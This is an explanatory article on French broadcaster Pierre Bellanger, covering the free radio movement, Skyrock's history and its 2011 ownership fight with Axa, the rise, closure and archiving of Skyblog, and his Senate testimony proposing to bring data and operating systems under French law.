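# Pierre Bellanger: free radio, Skyrock, Skyblog and digital sovereignty

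## From free radio to Skyrock

Pierre Bellanger (born 14 December 1958) is a French broadcaster and internet entrepreneur who founded the national music station Skyrock and still runs it. He also writes and speaks about digital sovereignty, meaning a state's power to apply its own laws to the data, software and networks its people use. He came to radio as a biology student in Paris in the late 1970s, when private broadcasting was illegal in France. In 1983 he co-founded a Paris station, La Voix du Lézard ("the lizard's voice"), and in 1986 he turned it into Skyrock. He published a book on the future of radio in 1992 and launched the blog platform Skyblog in 2002. In 2011 he fought his main shareholder for control of the company, and in 2014 he published *La Souveraineté numérique*, in which he argued for bringing data and software under French law.

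### The end of the state monopoly

A telegraph law of 1837 gave the French state a monopoly on long-distance communication, which it extended to radio in 1923, according to students at Paris Diderot university writing in a journal of the Paris art centre Bétonsalon (2011). The state still licensed some private stations until the Second World War, but an ordinance of 23 March 1945 abolished them. After that, the only private competition came from Radio Luxembourg, Radio Monte-Carlo and Europe n° 1, which broadcast to France in French from across the border. The law did not forbid this.

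FM made it cheap to break the monopoly. Most French people in the 1970s listened on long wave, which takes tall masts and a lot of power. An FM transmitter covers a much smaller area, but a few volunteers can carry, hide and run one. According to *Radios libres* (1980), an article in the weekly of the Parti Socialiste Unifié, a small left-wing party, low cost, light equipment and ease of use put the medium within reach of ordinary people. The article was about the often short-lived stations that protest movements set up. Unlicensed stations had spread earlier in Italy, where the monopoly covered only national broadcasting, and more than 200 local stations had used that gap by about 1977. The first French free radio stations (*radios libres*, which broadcast without permission before private FM became legal) got their transmitters from Bologna, Milan and Rome.

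Ecologists started Radio Verte in 1977, and trade unions and the Socialist party followed. In March 1979 the CGT union opened Lorraine Cœur d'Acier in the steel town of Longwy, which was facing thousands of redundancies. The station put its aerial on the church steeple, and local shops sold cheap FM sets so people could hear it. Its transmitter had 300 watts according to Bétonsalon and 600 according to the Parti Socialiste Unifié. When riot police came to clear the studio, someone rang the church bell and thousands of residents came out to protect it. The state jammed signals, seized equipment and in 1978 raised the penalties. One technician, Jean-Marc de Félice, responded to the jamming with a transmitter that drifted slowly along the FM band, until the jammers following it drowned out the public station FIP. Members of the movement also disagreed with each other, above all over whether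 stations should carry advertising.

Private radio became legal in steps after François Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981. The law of 9 November 1981 kept the state monopoly but let non-profit associations apply for revocable exemptions; anyone broadcasting without one risked a fine of 4,000 to 50,000 francs. The law of 29 July 1982 ended the monopoly and put a new regulator in charge of frequencies. Fifth Estate's *Anarchist Radio in France* (1983) counted 300 applicants in Paris for fewer than two dozen licences. Advertising became legal in August 1984, and in 1986 the state allowed stations to form networks.

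Many free stations became more commercial. *Que sont devenues les radios libres ?*, from INA, the national broadcasting archive, follows Radio Verte Fessenheim, whose activists once set up transmitters in the forest while French and German police looked for them. Its successor, Radio Dreyeckland, had become fully commercial by 2011, although a smaller station of the same name near Colmar continued the free radio tradition.

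### From La Voix du Lézard to Skyrock

Bellanger's role in the illegal years is unclear. Biographical notes place him in the movement as a student, and two stations, Radio Paris 80 and Cité Future, are often linked to him. The history of Skyrock in Bétonsalon mentions neither, so his role in them is best treated as unconfirmed. That history begins in 1983, a year after the monopoly ended, when he and Jean-Pierre Barbe founded La Voix du Lézard. Only listeners in the Paris region could receive the station.

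Bellanger (2025) later gave a more sweeping account in *The future is ours*, a speech to the Paris Radio Show. He described FM arriving in America, then Italy and finally France, after which "everyone had a voice", and told the audience of radio professionals, "That was us". Italy did come before France, but the speech treats the activists of 1977 to 1981 and the commercial networks that came after them as one group, even though those activists had disagreed bitterly about advertising. The historian Thierry Lefebvre writes that music, general and community stations across French radio all claim descent from the *radios libres* for the moral authority of the name, though that authority expired long ago. Skyrock even named its evening phone-in *Radio libre*.

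Bellanger wanted a national network, and in 1986, the year networks became legal, he turned La Voix du Lézard into Skyrock with the help of the magazine publishers Frank Ténot and Daniel Filipacchi. Skyrock first went on air on 21 March. Some biographies give 1985 as the founding date, which may refer to the creation of the company. The weekday schedule for 1987–88, preserved on the website Radioscope, still includes a half-hour programme called *La Voix du Lézard* at ten in the evening.

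### Rap, the regulator and the ratings

Skyrock started out playing rock, hence the name, and switched to rap and R&B in 1997. French law probably contributed to the change. In 1994 Parliament required private stations to devote at least 40 percent of their songs to music in French, half of it from new artists or new releases, and the rule took effect in January 1996. A station for teenagers now needed a lot of recent music in French, and French rappers were making it. The quota can't be the whole explanation, since it also applied to rivals such as NRJ and Fun Radio, which did not become rap stations. Bellanger went further than they did, which gave Skyrock a distinct offer for advertisers who wanted to reach 13-to-24-year-olds. The Guardian's *French radio station founder locks himself in office in shareholder row* (2011) credited the station with launching the careers of the country's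 biggest hip-hop stars.

The same audience brought trouble with the broadcasting regulator, then the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA). *Radio libre* put young callers on air from nine until midnight and drew about a million listeners a night. The CSA criticised its crude language. Bellanger replied that crudeness was "a blessing" in this setting because it loosened inhibitions and cleared up harmful ignorance. This is a reasonable defence of frank talk about sex, but a weaker answer to a regulator's worry about who is listening at nine in the evening.

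In the 2025 speech he also complained that regulators had "banned" some of the most popular stations from certain cities. "Banned" is a strong word for what may have been a refusal to allocate a frequency. France had more than 7,000 FM frequencies in use by 2011 and the band was close to full, so any regulator would have had to turn some applicants away. Either way, a national network loses listeners and advertising in any city where it cannot broadcast.

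Skyrock had 3.181 million listeners a day in September and October 2026, or 5.6 percent of the population aged 13 and over, according to Radio Actu's *Skyrock* (2026). That is 200,000 more than a year earlier, and the station ranks first in France among 13-to-24-year-olds. NRJ had 3.5 million, its lowest ever. Skyrock's breakfast show gained more listeners than any other music station's, rising by 54,000 to 320,000 in the average quarter-hour, and ranked third in Puremédias' *Audiences radios musicales* (2026).

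The daily total counts anyone who listened at least once between five in the morning and midnight, so it favors stations that people listen to briefly. In the official ratings for April to June, published in Médiamétrie's *Radio audience in France* (2026), Skyrock and the oldies station Nostalgie each reached 5.6 percent of the population. But Nostalgie's listeners stayed for an hour and 49 minutes and Skyrock's for an hour and 20 minutes, so Skyrock had 4.0 percent of all radio listening and Nostalgie had 5.5 percent. The autumn gain also looks smaller beside the rest of 2026, when Skyrock had 3.431 million listeners in the first quarter and 3.188 million in the second. In 2011 it had more than four million.

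### The fight with Axa

Bellanger founded Skyrock but did not own most of it. In 2006 Axa Private Equity, the buyout arm of the insurer Axa, acquired control from two other investment funds in a deal that observers put at less than €25 million. Such funds buy companies to resell them, and within two years Axa was trying to sell. Skyblog had made the group look far more valuable. Unquote's *AXA postpones sale of Skyrock.com* (2008) reported that the sale of the blog business was in doubt because no interesting offers had come in. About a week later, in November, Unquote's *AXA closing in on Skyrock sale* (2008) named the television company TF1 as a possible buyer. It also reported that Yahoo had tried to buy the company that summer for $400 million, which both Axa and Bellanger had thought too low. Axa was still the majority owner in 2011.

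*AXA PE mulling Skyrock sale* (Gille, 2011) put Axa's stake at 70 percent and Bellanger's at 30 percent. Turnover had fallen by €8 million in 2010, about a fifth, to €32.7 million. The company earned €2.5 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation but made no net profit. Axa hired two banks to study a sale, and on 12 April 2011 the board replaced Bellanger as chief executive with Marc Laufer. Bellanger remained chairman.

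He announced that he was moving into his office until the crisis was over. He argued that Axa meant to run the station down and sell it, at the cost of its independence, and said he would bid for the whole company himself. Staff protested, and hundreds of thousands of listeners took his side online. Infoconcert's *Un concert géant pour soutenir le ton Skyrock* announced a free protest concert for 30 April in the Place de la Nation, with performers likely to come from the rappers and singers who had objected to his removal, among them Soprano, Orelsan and Stromae. The Socialist party put out a statement supporting the station, François Hollande went on air to defend it, and the youth wing of President Sarkozy's party backed it too. With a presidential election a year away, they had little to lose by defending a station with four million mostly young listeners.

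Axa had the stronger financial case. It owned 70 percent of a company whose sales had fallen by a fifth, so it could reasonably want a new chief executive, and Bellanger shared the responsibility for passing up Yahoo's money. He was right that Axa wanted to sell, but his charge that it wanted to run the station down is harder to believe, because a seller normally wants the price to go up. In Bellanger's favor, the artists and the audience were loyal to him, which the accounts did not show, and the station might have had little value to a buyer without them.

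The bank Crédit Agricole settled the matter on 20 April. It announced that it would buy 30 percent of the group from Axa and pool it with Bellanger's 30 percent in a new joint company, of which Bellanger would own 51 percent and the bank 49 (Crédit Agricole, 2011). Bellanger's economic interest in Skyrock barely rose, to 30.6 percent (51 percent of 60), but he now controlled the station through the joint company. The bank, which described itself as the leading bank for young people, with 28 percent of that market, sent its chief executive on air the same afternoon to tell the listeners.

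Axa kept 40 percent and continued to look for a buyer. *AXA PE sells 30% stake in Skyrock to Crédit Agricole* (Gille, 2011) gave a reported value of €20–30 million for the 30 percent stake it sold, which implies €67–100 million for the whole group. That was several times what Axa is thought to have paid in 2006 and a fraction of what Yahoo had offered in 2008. By 2016 Bellanger was chief executive again as well as chairman.

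### What radio is for

Bellanger had been writing about the industry's prospects since 1992, when he published *La radio du futur*, whose subtitle refers to the seven challenges of commercial radio in France. In *Bellanger's future of radio*, a talk to the Radiodays Europe conference, Bellanger (2016) said that television had taken spectacle from radio, rolling news and then phone alerts had taken immediacy, and the internet had taken free music. He argued that a medium under such attack survives only if it has one quality that nobody can take away. For radio, he thought this was presence: a person keeping you company in the present moment, along with everyone else who is listening. He concluded that predictable, "robotised" stations, even those that were still successful, would lose out to actual machines.

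Much of the rest was about cost. A broadcast is free to the listener, but streaming on a phone uses about a gigabyte of mobile data a month for the average listener, a fifth of a typical five-gigabyte plan. Bellanger saw three ways to "maintain free radio" online. First, mobile masts could send one shared signal to every phone tuned to a station, which Skyrock had tested with Alcatel-Lucent and Orange in 2013. Second, operators or sponsors could leave radio apps out of the data allowance. Third, digital radio transmitters could carry internet data straight to phones, which the CSA had allowed Skyrock to try in June 2015.

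The second of these is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech. Bellanger warned that radio was becoming dependent on telecoms operators and asked for equal treatment of all media, but an operator that exempts some apps from its data charges does not treat all media equally. He also called listening choices part of a person's privacy, but looked forward to advertisements chosen by location and anonymised listener profile.

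Nine years later, in the January 2025 speech, Bellanger had less to say about transmission. He joked that digital radio, with its licences and special receivers, was digital "as if nothing had changed". He said American railway companies had gone wrong by thinking they were in the railway business rather than the transport business, and that radio stations would make the same mistake if they identified themselves with their transmitters and frequencies. "We are human connections at scale", he said. He also said that more than two-thirds of people still listened to the radio every day. That was about right, as Médiamétrie put the figure at 66.7 percent that spring, slipping to 65.9 percent a year later.

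His best evidence is Skyrock itself, which claims more than 41 million followers across its social networks and close to 300 million views a month, numbers no FM licence could have brought it. But these figures come from the platforms, and in the same speech he accused the global platforms of measuring their own success with "unverifiable metrics skewed in their favor".

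## Skyblog and the online services before it

### Minitel and France en Ligne

France had online services long before it had the web. In 1982 the state post and telephone service launched Minitel nationwide, a terminal that plugged into the phone line and let people shop or book train tickets from home. By 1996 about 10,000 companies had built almost 26,000 services for it, according to History of Information's *The Minitel*. France Télécom estimated that 25 million people were using it at the end of 1999, in a population of 60 million. Minitel closed in 2012.

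Bellanger wanted the state operator to lead on the internet too. In May 2019 he told a Senate inquiry, under oath, that in 1993 he had proposed that France Télécom create its first internet services company, France en Ligne, modelled on an existing American service (transcript in Longuet, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur la souveraineté numérique*, 2019). He chose a public operator because he saw the network as a public matter, a surprising view for someone whose own trade, private radio, existed because activists had broken a state monopoly. Other accounts date the company to 1994, which could fit a proposal made the year before.

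It is unclear what happened to France en Ligne. On 2 May 1996, France Télécom launched a different service, Wanadoo, for the mass market. Tech Monitor reported that France Télécom was aiming for 30 percent of the French market by 2000, with Wanadoo priced higher than its main rival, AOL France.

In the same testimony Bellanger said that the internet had entered France as a stowaway. The country already had Minitel, and it had never rolled out Cyclades, a network designed by the French engineer Louis Pouzin, even though American engineers drew on his design. His account is partly convincing, because a country with a working national network had less reason to adopt a new one quickly. But Minitel had also taught millions of French people to use a screen and a keyboard for everyday business, which must have helped later online services.

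### How a Skyblog worked

Skyblog opened on 17 December 2002 as a side project of the radio station. Bellanger took the idea from American blogging sites. Accounts were free, and the slogan, "Ici T Libre", was text-message French for "here, you are free". CJR's *An influential early blogging platform logs off* (2023) cites Guillaume Sire, a lecturer at the University of Toulouse, on the commercial reasoning. Many media companies at the time had no way of making money from their websites, which repeated their broadcasts or articles. Skyrock built a separate service that advertisers wanted, and its users wrote the content unpaid.

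Every post had a title, a picture, a text and a space for visitors' comments. According to Fluckiger's *La sociabilité juvénile instrumentée* (2006), the format was rigid, and bloggers could change little beyond the colours of the page and the lettering. But Pauline Ferrari, a technology journalist who had three Skyblogs as a teenager, said in a Modern Ghana feature that you could customise the wall behind the posts "to infinity", and that she went into the HTML to work out how to make hers pink and sparkly. The two accounts could both be right if bloggers could customise the background but not the format of the posts.

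Readers found new blogs mainly through the list of "my favourite Skyblogs" that each author could display. One boy of about 12 told Fluckiger that he had started from his brother's blog, followed the lists and perhaps visited every Skyblog there was. The station's website also brought people in. Another pupil had signed up there to chat and meet people, and a message then asked him whether he wanted to create a Skyblog.

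Skyrock seems to have controlled the blogs only lightly. It disabled the right mouse button on pictures to stop visitors copying them, but pupils soon taught each other to get around this by pressing both buttons at once. About half the photos of friends on one girl's computer came from Skyblogs. Some boys posted pictures of guns, which the company either missed or tolerated. Some schools expelled pupils for insulting staff on their blogs. During the riots of autumn 2005, the police asked Skyblog to close a number of blogs accused of inciting violence, so at least some of the pressure to moderate came from outside the company.

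### What teenagers did with it

Fluckiger watched a group of friends aged about 14 take up Skyblog together during his fieldwork at a middle school near Paris, where most pupils came from two large housing estates. He spent several months in the school's classrooms and playground and at a local social centre, recorded interviews with about ten pupils, and analysed some twenty blogs.

Four of the pupils had started blogs separately in May and June 2005. At the start of the next school year one boy, whom Fluckiger calls Frédéric, added two of the girls' blogs to his list of favourites, and his page became a meeting point. Several others created blogs within days. The pupils wrote for each other, although anyone could read the pages. Most posts introduced a friend with a photo and a few lines, or described an evening out, and almost all the comments came from people the author already knew.

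Children of 11 or 12 mostly didn't want a blog of their own. They read the blogs of older teenagers on the estate to find out which rappers, cars and clothing brands to admire, and sometimes left insults. Other pupils wanted strangers to read their blogs, and wrote comic stories in proper French instead of text-message spelling. Astrid Perdrix, who began a Harry Potter blog at about 14 while off school sick, built it into one of the most visited on the platform in 2005. Young women from the suburbs published their life stories in instalments, known as *chroniques*, which could attract several thousand readers.

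Posts about politics were rarer. On 6 November 2005 Frédéric posted a picture of a burning car and asked his friends what they thought of the riots. Cars had burned on the pupils' own estates and they talked about it constantly at school, but the post drew seven comments, while some of his others had more than fifty. A friend told Fluckiger that a blog wasn't made for talking about that, and Frédéric deleted the post a few weeks later.

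CJR gives a more political picture, reporting that around a thousand blogs appeared on the platform in 2006 during the protests against a plan to weaken young workers' job protection, which the government then dropped. That was about one in 4,400 of the blogs Skyblog claimed that spring. Fluckiger's group was small and came from one school, and he expected the rules to vary with age and social background. He noticed more posts on such subjects in older pupils' blogs.

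### Growth and decline

Skyblog's home page listed 4,376,200 blogs on 1 April 2006. This figure is a better measure of how many people had tried the service than of how many were using it, since some of the pupils Fluckiger studied had given up their blogs within weeks. In May 2007 the company dropped the Skyblog name and relaunched the site as Skyrock.com, a social network with profiles and messages as well as blogs. In June 2008 the site had over 21 million visitors and ranked seventh among the world's social networks. At its height it hosted around 30 million blogs.

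By then Skyblog was losing its home market. Facebook had about 2 million visitors in France when it launched in French in early 2008, while Skyblog had 10 million. By December Facebook had an estimated 12 million. Yahoo made its offer for the company that summer, so Axa and Bellanger were holding out for a higher price just as Skyblog lost its lead. By 2011 only 3 percent of French users aged 8 to 17 were active on Skyblog, against 48 percent on Facebook, according to The Blog Herald's *3 million French bloggers*. These figures come from a trade site and are best treated as rough.

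Bellanger has mostly blamed Skyblog's decline on a lack of money. He told the senators that one big social network had spent a billion euros before it had a business plan, and invited them to try that with their bank. Skyrock had no such backing, and in 2008 its majority owner was looking to exit rather than finance years of losses. But Skyblog started that year with five times Facebook's French audience and had lost the lead by the end of it, and a lack of capital usually takes longer to have that effect. Bellanger has also conceded that the American products were attractive.

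Ferrari's explanation is simpler. Facebook seemed more global and more grown-up, most of her friends switched at about the same time, and "we just let our Skyblogs die in a corner". This fits what Fluckiger saw. Blogs could spread through a circle of friends in a few days, and his pupils came for comments from people they knew. Once enough of those people had moved elsewhere, the rest had little reason to stay and could also leave quickly.

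Two other explanations are technical. Skyblog was built for desktop computers and adapted badly to smartphones, and it relied on Adobe Flash, a program for animation and video that the main browsers dropped in 2020. These problems probably help to explain why the site never recovered, but not what happened in 2008, when few teenagers had a smartphone and Flash still worked in the main desktop browsers.

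### The closure

Skyrock announced on 16 June 2023 that it would shut Skyblog on 21 August "to comply with legislation on personal data". Archive Team, a group of volunteers who copy websites before they disappear, quotes the announcement on its *Skyblog* page. Bellanger also cited technical obstacles. He told Radio France that the company could either rebuild the site completely, which would erase its historic culture, or preserve it as a "sociological treasure".

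The legal reason is plausible but incomplete. The European Union's data-protection regulation had applied since May 2018, so it can't by itself explain a closure five years later. (Bellanger had told the senators in 2019 that the regulation's reliance on users' consent was a "parody".) More likely, the law and the old software each made the other harder to deal with. Skyrock was responsible for millions of pages of photos and confidences, many posted by people who were minors at the time and had since forgotten their passwords. Bringing all that up to date would have been expensive for a site whose audience had left years before.

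Users had nine weeks to save their pages. Skyrock gave them no export tool, only instructions for using general website-copying software, and Archive Team's volunteers made a partial copy. The company kept Skred, an encrypted messaging app it had launched in 2017, which asks for no phone number or email address. Skred is nearly the opposite of Skyblog, whose founders had promised teenagers that they could speak to anyone. It had a claimed 17 million users in 2023.

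### The archive

Daffini (2010), in *Dépôt légal numérique*, a thesis for the French library school, asked whether the state should preserve teenagers' blogs. Adults looked down on the blogs for their poor spelling and lack of substance, and many revealed intimate details about minors, who might later want those details forgotten. Daffini thought the blogs had enough value as a record of the period to justify a representative collection.

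French law already allowed Skyblog to be archived. Publishers have had to deposit copies of their books with the state since the sixteenth century, and a law of 2006 extended this duty to the web. INA, the broadcasting archive, collects the websites of radio and television, and the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), the national library, collects the rest. They may use robots to copy public pages without asking permission, and in return the public can consult the copies only on site. Skyblog was a radio station's website written by listeners, so it fell between the two collections, and both institutions helped archive it. INA's wider collection covers about 16,000 websites, according to IIPC's *Institut national de l'audiovisuel*, but the detailed figures for Skyblog all come from the BnF.

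The library's robots worked from 28 August to 17 November 2023 and saved 12,607,289 blogs, with more than a billion images. BnF (2024) gives the duration as 85 days, though the dates add up to 82. The robots started a week after Skyblog closed to the public, so Skyrock presumably left its servers open to the library. The blogs made up nearly 30 percent of the web addresses the library collected that year.

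Of the 33 million blogs that users had created over twenty years, 12.6 million were still online in 2023, according to Bermès and Hervieu, in *La machine voit-elle le kitsch?* (2026). The rest had disappeared before the library's crawlers began copying the site. Press reports at the time gave a figure of 19 million Skyblogs still online, but this may be a rough count of blogs and profile pages together. The archive has 7.4 million profile pages, which bring the total to 20 million. The library therefore probably didn't miss a third of the blogs, as the press figure would suggest, although no published source confirms this explanation. The whole archive takes up about 40 terabytes and contains more than 500 million posts, or about 40 per blog.

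People can read the archive only in the library's reading rooms in Paris or Avignon, which require a research pass, or at partner libraries that offer access. BnF's *Guide Archives internet* (2025) lists personal research as a good enough reason, so former bloggers can look up their own pages. They need to know the address, however, and Ferrari has forgotten the name of at least one of her blogs.

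Researchers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Skybox is meant to help them get round it by giving them a shared workspace where they can extract smaller sets of blogs and map the links between them. The library runs the project with the École nationale des chartes, a Paris school that trains archivists, on a budget of €219,450. A full-text index would be a huge job and might not work, and many searches would fail anyway because of the text-message spelling. The library could put together guided tours, as it does for other collections, but these would display the profiles of people who were then teenagers. Skyrock had said that the archives would receive anonymised data, but researchers can still find blogs by searching for words in the usernames, so at least the pseudonyms survived.

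Bermès and Hervieu are using these tools to study kitsch, such as the glittering dolphins, leopard-print backgrounds and kittens framed in flowers that covered the site. They chose 50,000 images, about 0.005 percent of the collection by their count. In their first method, they pick blogs by username, check them by eye and follow their links to find others. They load the pictures into Panoptic, a program that groups images by visual similarity or by a text description, and then label features such as ornate borders, gold tones and angels. A second method, still in testing in 2026, applies those labels to blogs chosen at random. In a third, still untried, the software would sort the pictures without labels, to see whether it finds groupings that people have missed.

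## The plan to bring data and software under French law

### The book and the word *résogiciel*

Bellanger published *La souveraineté numérique* (Stock) in January 2014. Facebook had by then taken most of Skyblog's audience, and seven months earlier Edward Snowden had revealed how much data American intelligence collected through American internet companies. The book's back cover says the internet is draining France of jobs, data, privacy, intellectual property, tax revenue and sovereignty, and will devour the middle classes. It says France and Europe have no control over this because Americans run the network and its services. Bellanger proposed a government commissariat to develop a sovereign operating system, meaning one under French public control.

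He also coined a word, *résogiciel*, from *réseau* (network) and *logiciel* (software), for networks, software and services that one company combines and controls. On smartphones, for example, the company that writes the operating system usually also runs the app store and the user's account, mail and maps, so a business that wants to reach phone owners has to accept its rules. Bellanger told the Senate inquiry of May 2019 that a platform had refused a large French bank's app update, and that a message from Dublin said the bank's encryption protocol was not accessible. He named neither the bank nor the platform. The story does not establish his conclusion that banking secrecy no longer existed, because a platform can ask how an app encrypts data without being able to read anyone's account. But if the story is true, a foreign company was deciding which encryption a French bank could use.

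In 2014 the economy minister, Arnaud Montebourg, suggested a French operating system based on Bellanger's idea of the *résogiciel*, according to *Un système d'exploitation français pour la souveraineté numérique* (2016), an article on the free-software site LinuxFr.

### The arithmetic of networks

Bellanger was the first witness the senators heard, and he began by explaining why everything was moving online. He said a machine's value is proportional to the square of the number of machines on its network. Expanding a network by 10 percent, from ten machines to eleven, would therefore make each machine 21 percent more valuable, since 10² is 100 and 11² is 121.

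Under Metcalfe's law, the usual rule, the value of the whole network grows with the square of the number of machines, because the number of possible connections grows at roughly that rate. Going from 10 machines to 11 therefore raises the total value from 100 to 121, a gain of 21 percent, and each machine's share from 10 to 11, a gain of 10 percent. Under Bellanger's version, which applies the square to each machine, the total would rise from 1,000 to 1,331, so one extra machine would add about a third to the network's value.

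His broader point holds despite the mistake. Even at 10 percent, each person who joins makes the network more attractive to the next, which helps big networks extend their lead over small ones. But the formula gives every connection equal value, and the teenagers on Skyblog mostly cared about their friends, so the site's early lead over Facebook did not save it.

He also said that machines multiply their capacity by a million every twenty years, that software advances 43 times faster, and that the two together become 43 trillion times more effective. A million-fold gain in twenty years requires doubling every year, whereas the common version of Moore's law, doubling every two years, gives a gain of about a thousand. The 43 probably comes from a benchmark by the mathematician Martin Grötschel, in which one planning problem ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Processors accounted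 for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for 43,000. The benchmark covers only one kind of problem, so it is weak evidence about software in general.

Bellanger wanted to tax data, which he valued at 10 to 15 percent of national product. He argued that organisations waste resources to protect themselves against uncertainty. His examples were the 40 percent of newspapers that go unsold because publishers supply every kiosk, the half of all food that is lost between farm and plate, and the fifth of water that leaks out of pipes. He put the cost of such waste at 10 to 15 percent of the value of companies and public bodies, and reasoned that data are worth a similar share of national product because they replace uncertainty with knowledge. This estimate is a ceiling at best, because it assumes that data could remove all the waste for free. Some of the waste also has other causes, such as leaking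 pipes, which a water company would have to repair even if it could forecast demand perfectly.

### Territory, border and common rule

Bellanger told the senators that a republic needs a population, a territory with a border, and a common rule, and that France had none of these on the network. He proposed to create them by law.

Bellanger started with the territory, which he defined as the linked data of all the nation's citizens. In *Comment gagner une guerre perdue ?*, an article for a French journal of security and justice, he compares the usual idea of personal data to a bag of marbles, in which each marble describes only its source. He thinks real data are more like a ball of wool. An appointment, for example, concerns everyone who attends it, and following such links from person to person would eventually lead to the whole population. He calls the result a "sovereign common good" (*bien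 commun souverain*). It is common because nobody's data can be separated from everyone else's, and sovereign because information about a whole people bears on its security.

Under the plan, encryption would serve as a border, controlling who can read data as guards control who crosses a physical border. Companies that collected data in France would have to encrypt some or all of it with protocols set under French authority.

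Bellanger has proposed two ways for software to supply the common rule. In the article, he wanted France to build its own operating system from free software, starting with the Linux kernel, the core program that many free systems share. France could give the code to European and African partners, and each country would keep its own encryption keys. He asked the senators for an easier measure that would keep American and Chinese phones on sale but require their makers to write French rules into their operating systems. He compared this to the European label that a Chinese toy must carry even in an American-owned shop.

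Companies would also have to store the data in France and encrypt whatever left the country. An investigating judge could then examine an algorithm without being told that it was abroad and out of reach. The state would tax companies where they collected data, which Bellanger calls the "dataxe". He gave the senators no rate and no method for valuing the data. Two months later Parliament passed a 3 percent tax on the French digital revenue of the largest internet companies. This tax follows his principle of taxing where the users are, but it is based on revenue and doesn't require valuing the data.

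Bellanger insisted he did not want a closed national network. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, would become a data agency and make agreements with its counterparts abroad, and a German company wanting to do business in France would apply through them. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, is a serious obstacle to this. It bars member states from restricting the movement of personal data within the Union on data-protection grounds, so France could not simply order a German company to keep its French customers' data in France. In the article Bellanger allowed storage on "national or European" territory, which would be much easier to reconcile with EU rules.

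### Who owns an address book?

Bellanger used his address book, which contains the details of his friends and family, as an example of jointly owned data. He said that whoever keeps an address book has the right to correct or delete its contents, but that this right is inseparable from the rights of the people listed. He wanted the law to forbid people from giving an app access to their address book unless the app was expressly authorised to ask for it.

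Any system that relies on individual consent has a weakness, because one person can hand over other people's data. If a woman with 200 contacts installs a messaging app and taps "allow", the company gets the details of 201 people, though only she agreed. Fifty of her friends may have refused the same app, but it still gets their numbers from her phone.

The 201 people do not necessarily own the address book together. France's 1978 data-protection law already protected the people whom information identified, whoever had recorded it. Each of the woman's friends can therefore have rights against the company without owning a share of her contacts. A French address book may also include a cousin in Belgium and a colleague in Morocco, and if being linked makes people co-owners, there is no reason to limit ownership to French citizens.

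In his article Bellanger calls the linked data a national *indivision*, the Civil Code's term for property that several people own together, such as a house inherited by siblings. The term is awkward because, under article 815 of the Code, nobody can be forced to remain in an *indivision*, and any co-owner can ask for the property to be divided unless a court or an agreement has postponed it. If the rule applied to data, any citizen could demand to leave the sovereign common good. It is also hard to see what they would take with them, since two people can't split a phone number the way siblings can divide a house, with one keeping it and paying the others for their shares.

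French law has models that suit the plan better. Courts accept permanent joint ownership of a courtyard or passage essential to several neighbouring houses. Article 714 of the Civil Code recognises things that belong to nobody and that everyone may use, and leaves other laws to regulate their use. Parliament could also write an exception to article 815. Article 815 is therefore a problem for the word *indivision* more than for the plan. But whatever the data's legal status, someone would have to make decisions about them for 67 million people, and Bellanger gives that job to the state.

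### The senators' objections

Senator Patrick Chaize said that the state had already invested heavily in a national cloud and failed, and he asked why. CIO Online calls the French attempt at a sovereign cloud Andromède. Bellanger replied that such clouds use foreign-made servers, which come under American laws such as the Patriot Act and the Cloud Act, and that the data has no legal status. That might explain why a French cloud was not sovereign, but it doesn't answer Chaize's question. But the Cloud Act applies to companies under American jurisdiction, wherever they keep the data and whoever made their servers. Bellanger's own demand for storage in France would therefore achieve little if Microsoft or Amazon ran the French servers.

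Chaize also worried about the energy that so much encryption would use. Bellanger said that bitcoin was the real problem, and that computing power was doubling every year and would absorb the extra load. He did not mention that most web traffic was already encrypted by 2019, which would have supported his case.

Gérard Longuet, the senator who wrote the inquiry's report, thought people gave up their data gladly because the benefit was immediate and the risk vague. He asked whether the common good would be compulsory or optional. Bellanger did not answer directly, but he compared it to seat belts, helmets and vaccination, saying that in a democracy people may harm themselves but not others. This suggests he would make it compulsory.

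Bellanger gave a good example of how one person's data can harm another. Insurers can use some people's health data to design policies for others with a similar profile. Someone who shares nothing may then pay more because of what similar people have shared. He added that till receipts could now be used to predict colon cancer. The insurance example is a better argument for collective rules than the address book, because people cannot prevent this harm by guarding their own data. Even so, Parliament could forbid insurers to use such predictions without making the nation's data common property.

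When Senator Sylvie Robert objected that the GDPR already offered protection, Bellanger replied by pointing to the till receipts. Earlier in the hearing he had said that the regulation resulted from a remarkable growth in awareness, but that everyone consents absent-mindedly several times a day to reach what they want to read. He also doubted that anyone outside Europe would recognise its penalties. He was right about consent but too pessimistic about penalties, as the CNIL had fined Google €50 million under the regulation four months earlier.

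Longuet remarked that, for the founder of a free radio station, Bellanger was particularly trusting of the state. Bellanger replied that he sent his children to state schools and went to public hospitals. He argued that some state always controls the network, and said he preferred one where he could vote.

This is a good argument against leaving the matter to American companies, since French voters can't remove their directors. But France also had an elected government in 1978, when it was jamming the free stations and raising the penalties for running them. Bellanger's plan would give such a government authority over the encryption and operating system of every phone in the country, and he said little about who would stop it from abusing that power.

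### The sovereign operating system in Parliament

Deputies had already tried to put part of the plan into law in January 2016, when the National Assembly was examining a government bill "for a digital Republic". Martin-Lalande, Daubresse and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Amendement n° CL116* that the government report within six months on creating a commissariat for digital sovereignty, which would produce an operating system "for everyone's use". The fourteen sponsors, mostly from the right-wing opposition, argued that foreign control of networks and software endangered national security, civil liberties and French companies. They called the operating system the key to sovereignty because every connected machine runs on one. They credited Bellanger with showing that a French system would let the state apply its laws online.

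They withdrew their amendment, but a similar one passed. *Amendement n° CL129*, by the Socialists Batho and Grandguillaume (2016), set a three-month deadline for the report and added encryption protocols to the commissariat's tasks. They quoted Bellanger's book, which defines digital sovereignty as continuing the Republic and its rights on digital networks. The law committee adopted the amendment on 13 January, and the full Assembly confirmed it a week later.

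The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2016), in *Un OS souverain, c'est quoi, et ça mène à quoi ?*, complained that the deputies had voted for an operating system without defining the term. It could mean only the program that manages the hardware, or all the software that comes with a new computer. He argued that writing all of it from scratch would be a "colossal" job that only a company the size of Microsoft or the worldwide community of free-software developers could do. He thought it more realistic to adapt an existing free system, as North Korea had done with Red Star and the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had done with CLIP. ANSSI had been developing the Linux-based CLIP since 2005 for operators of vital infrastructure, but the deputies had not mentioned it.

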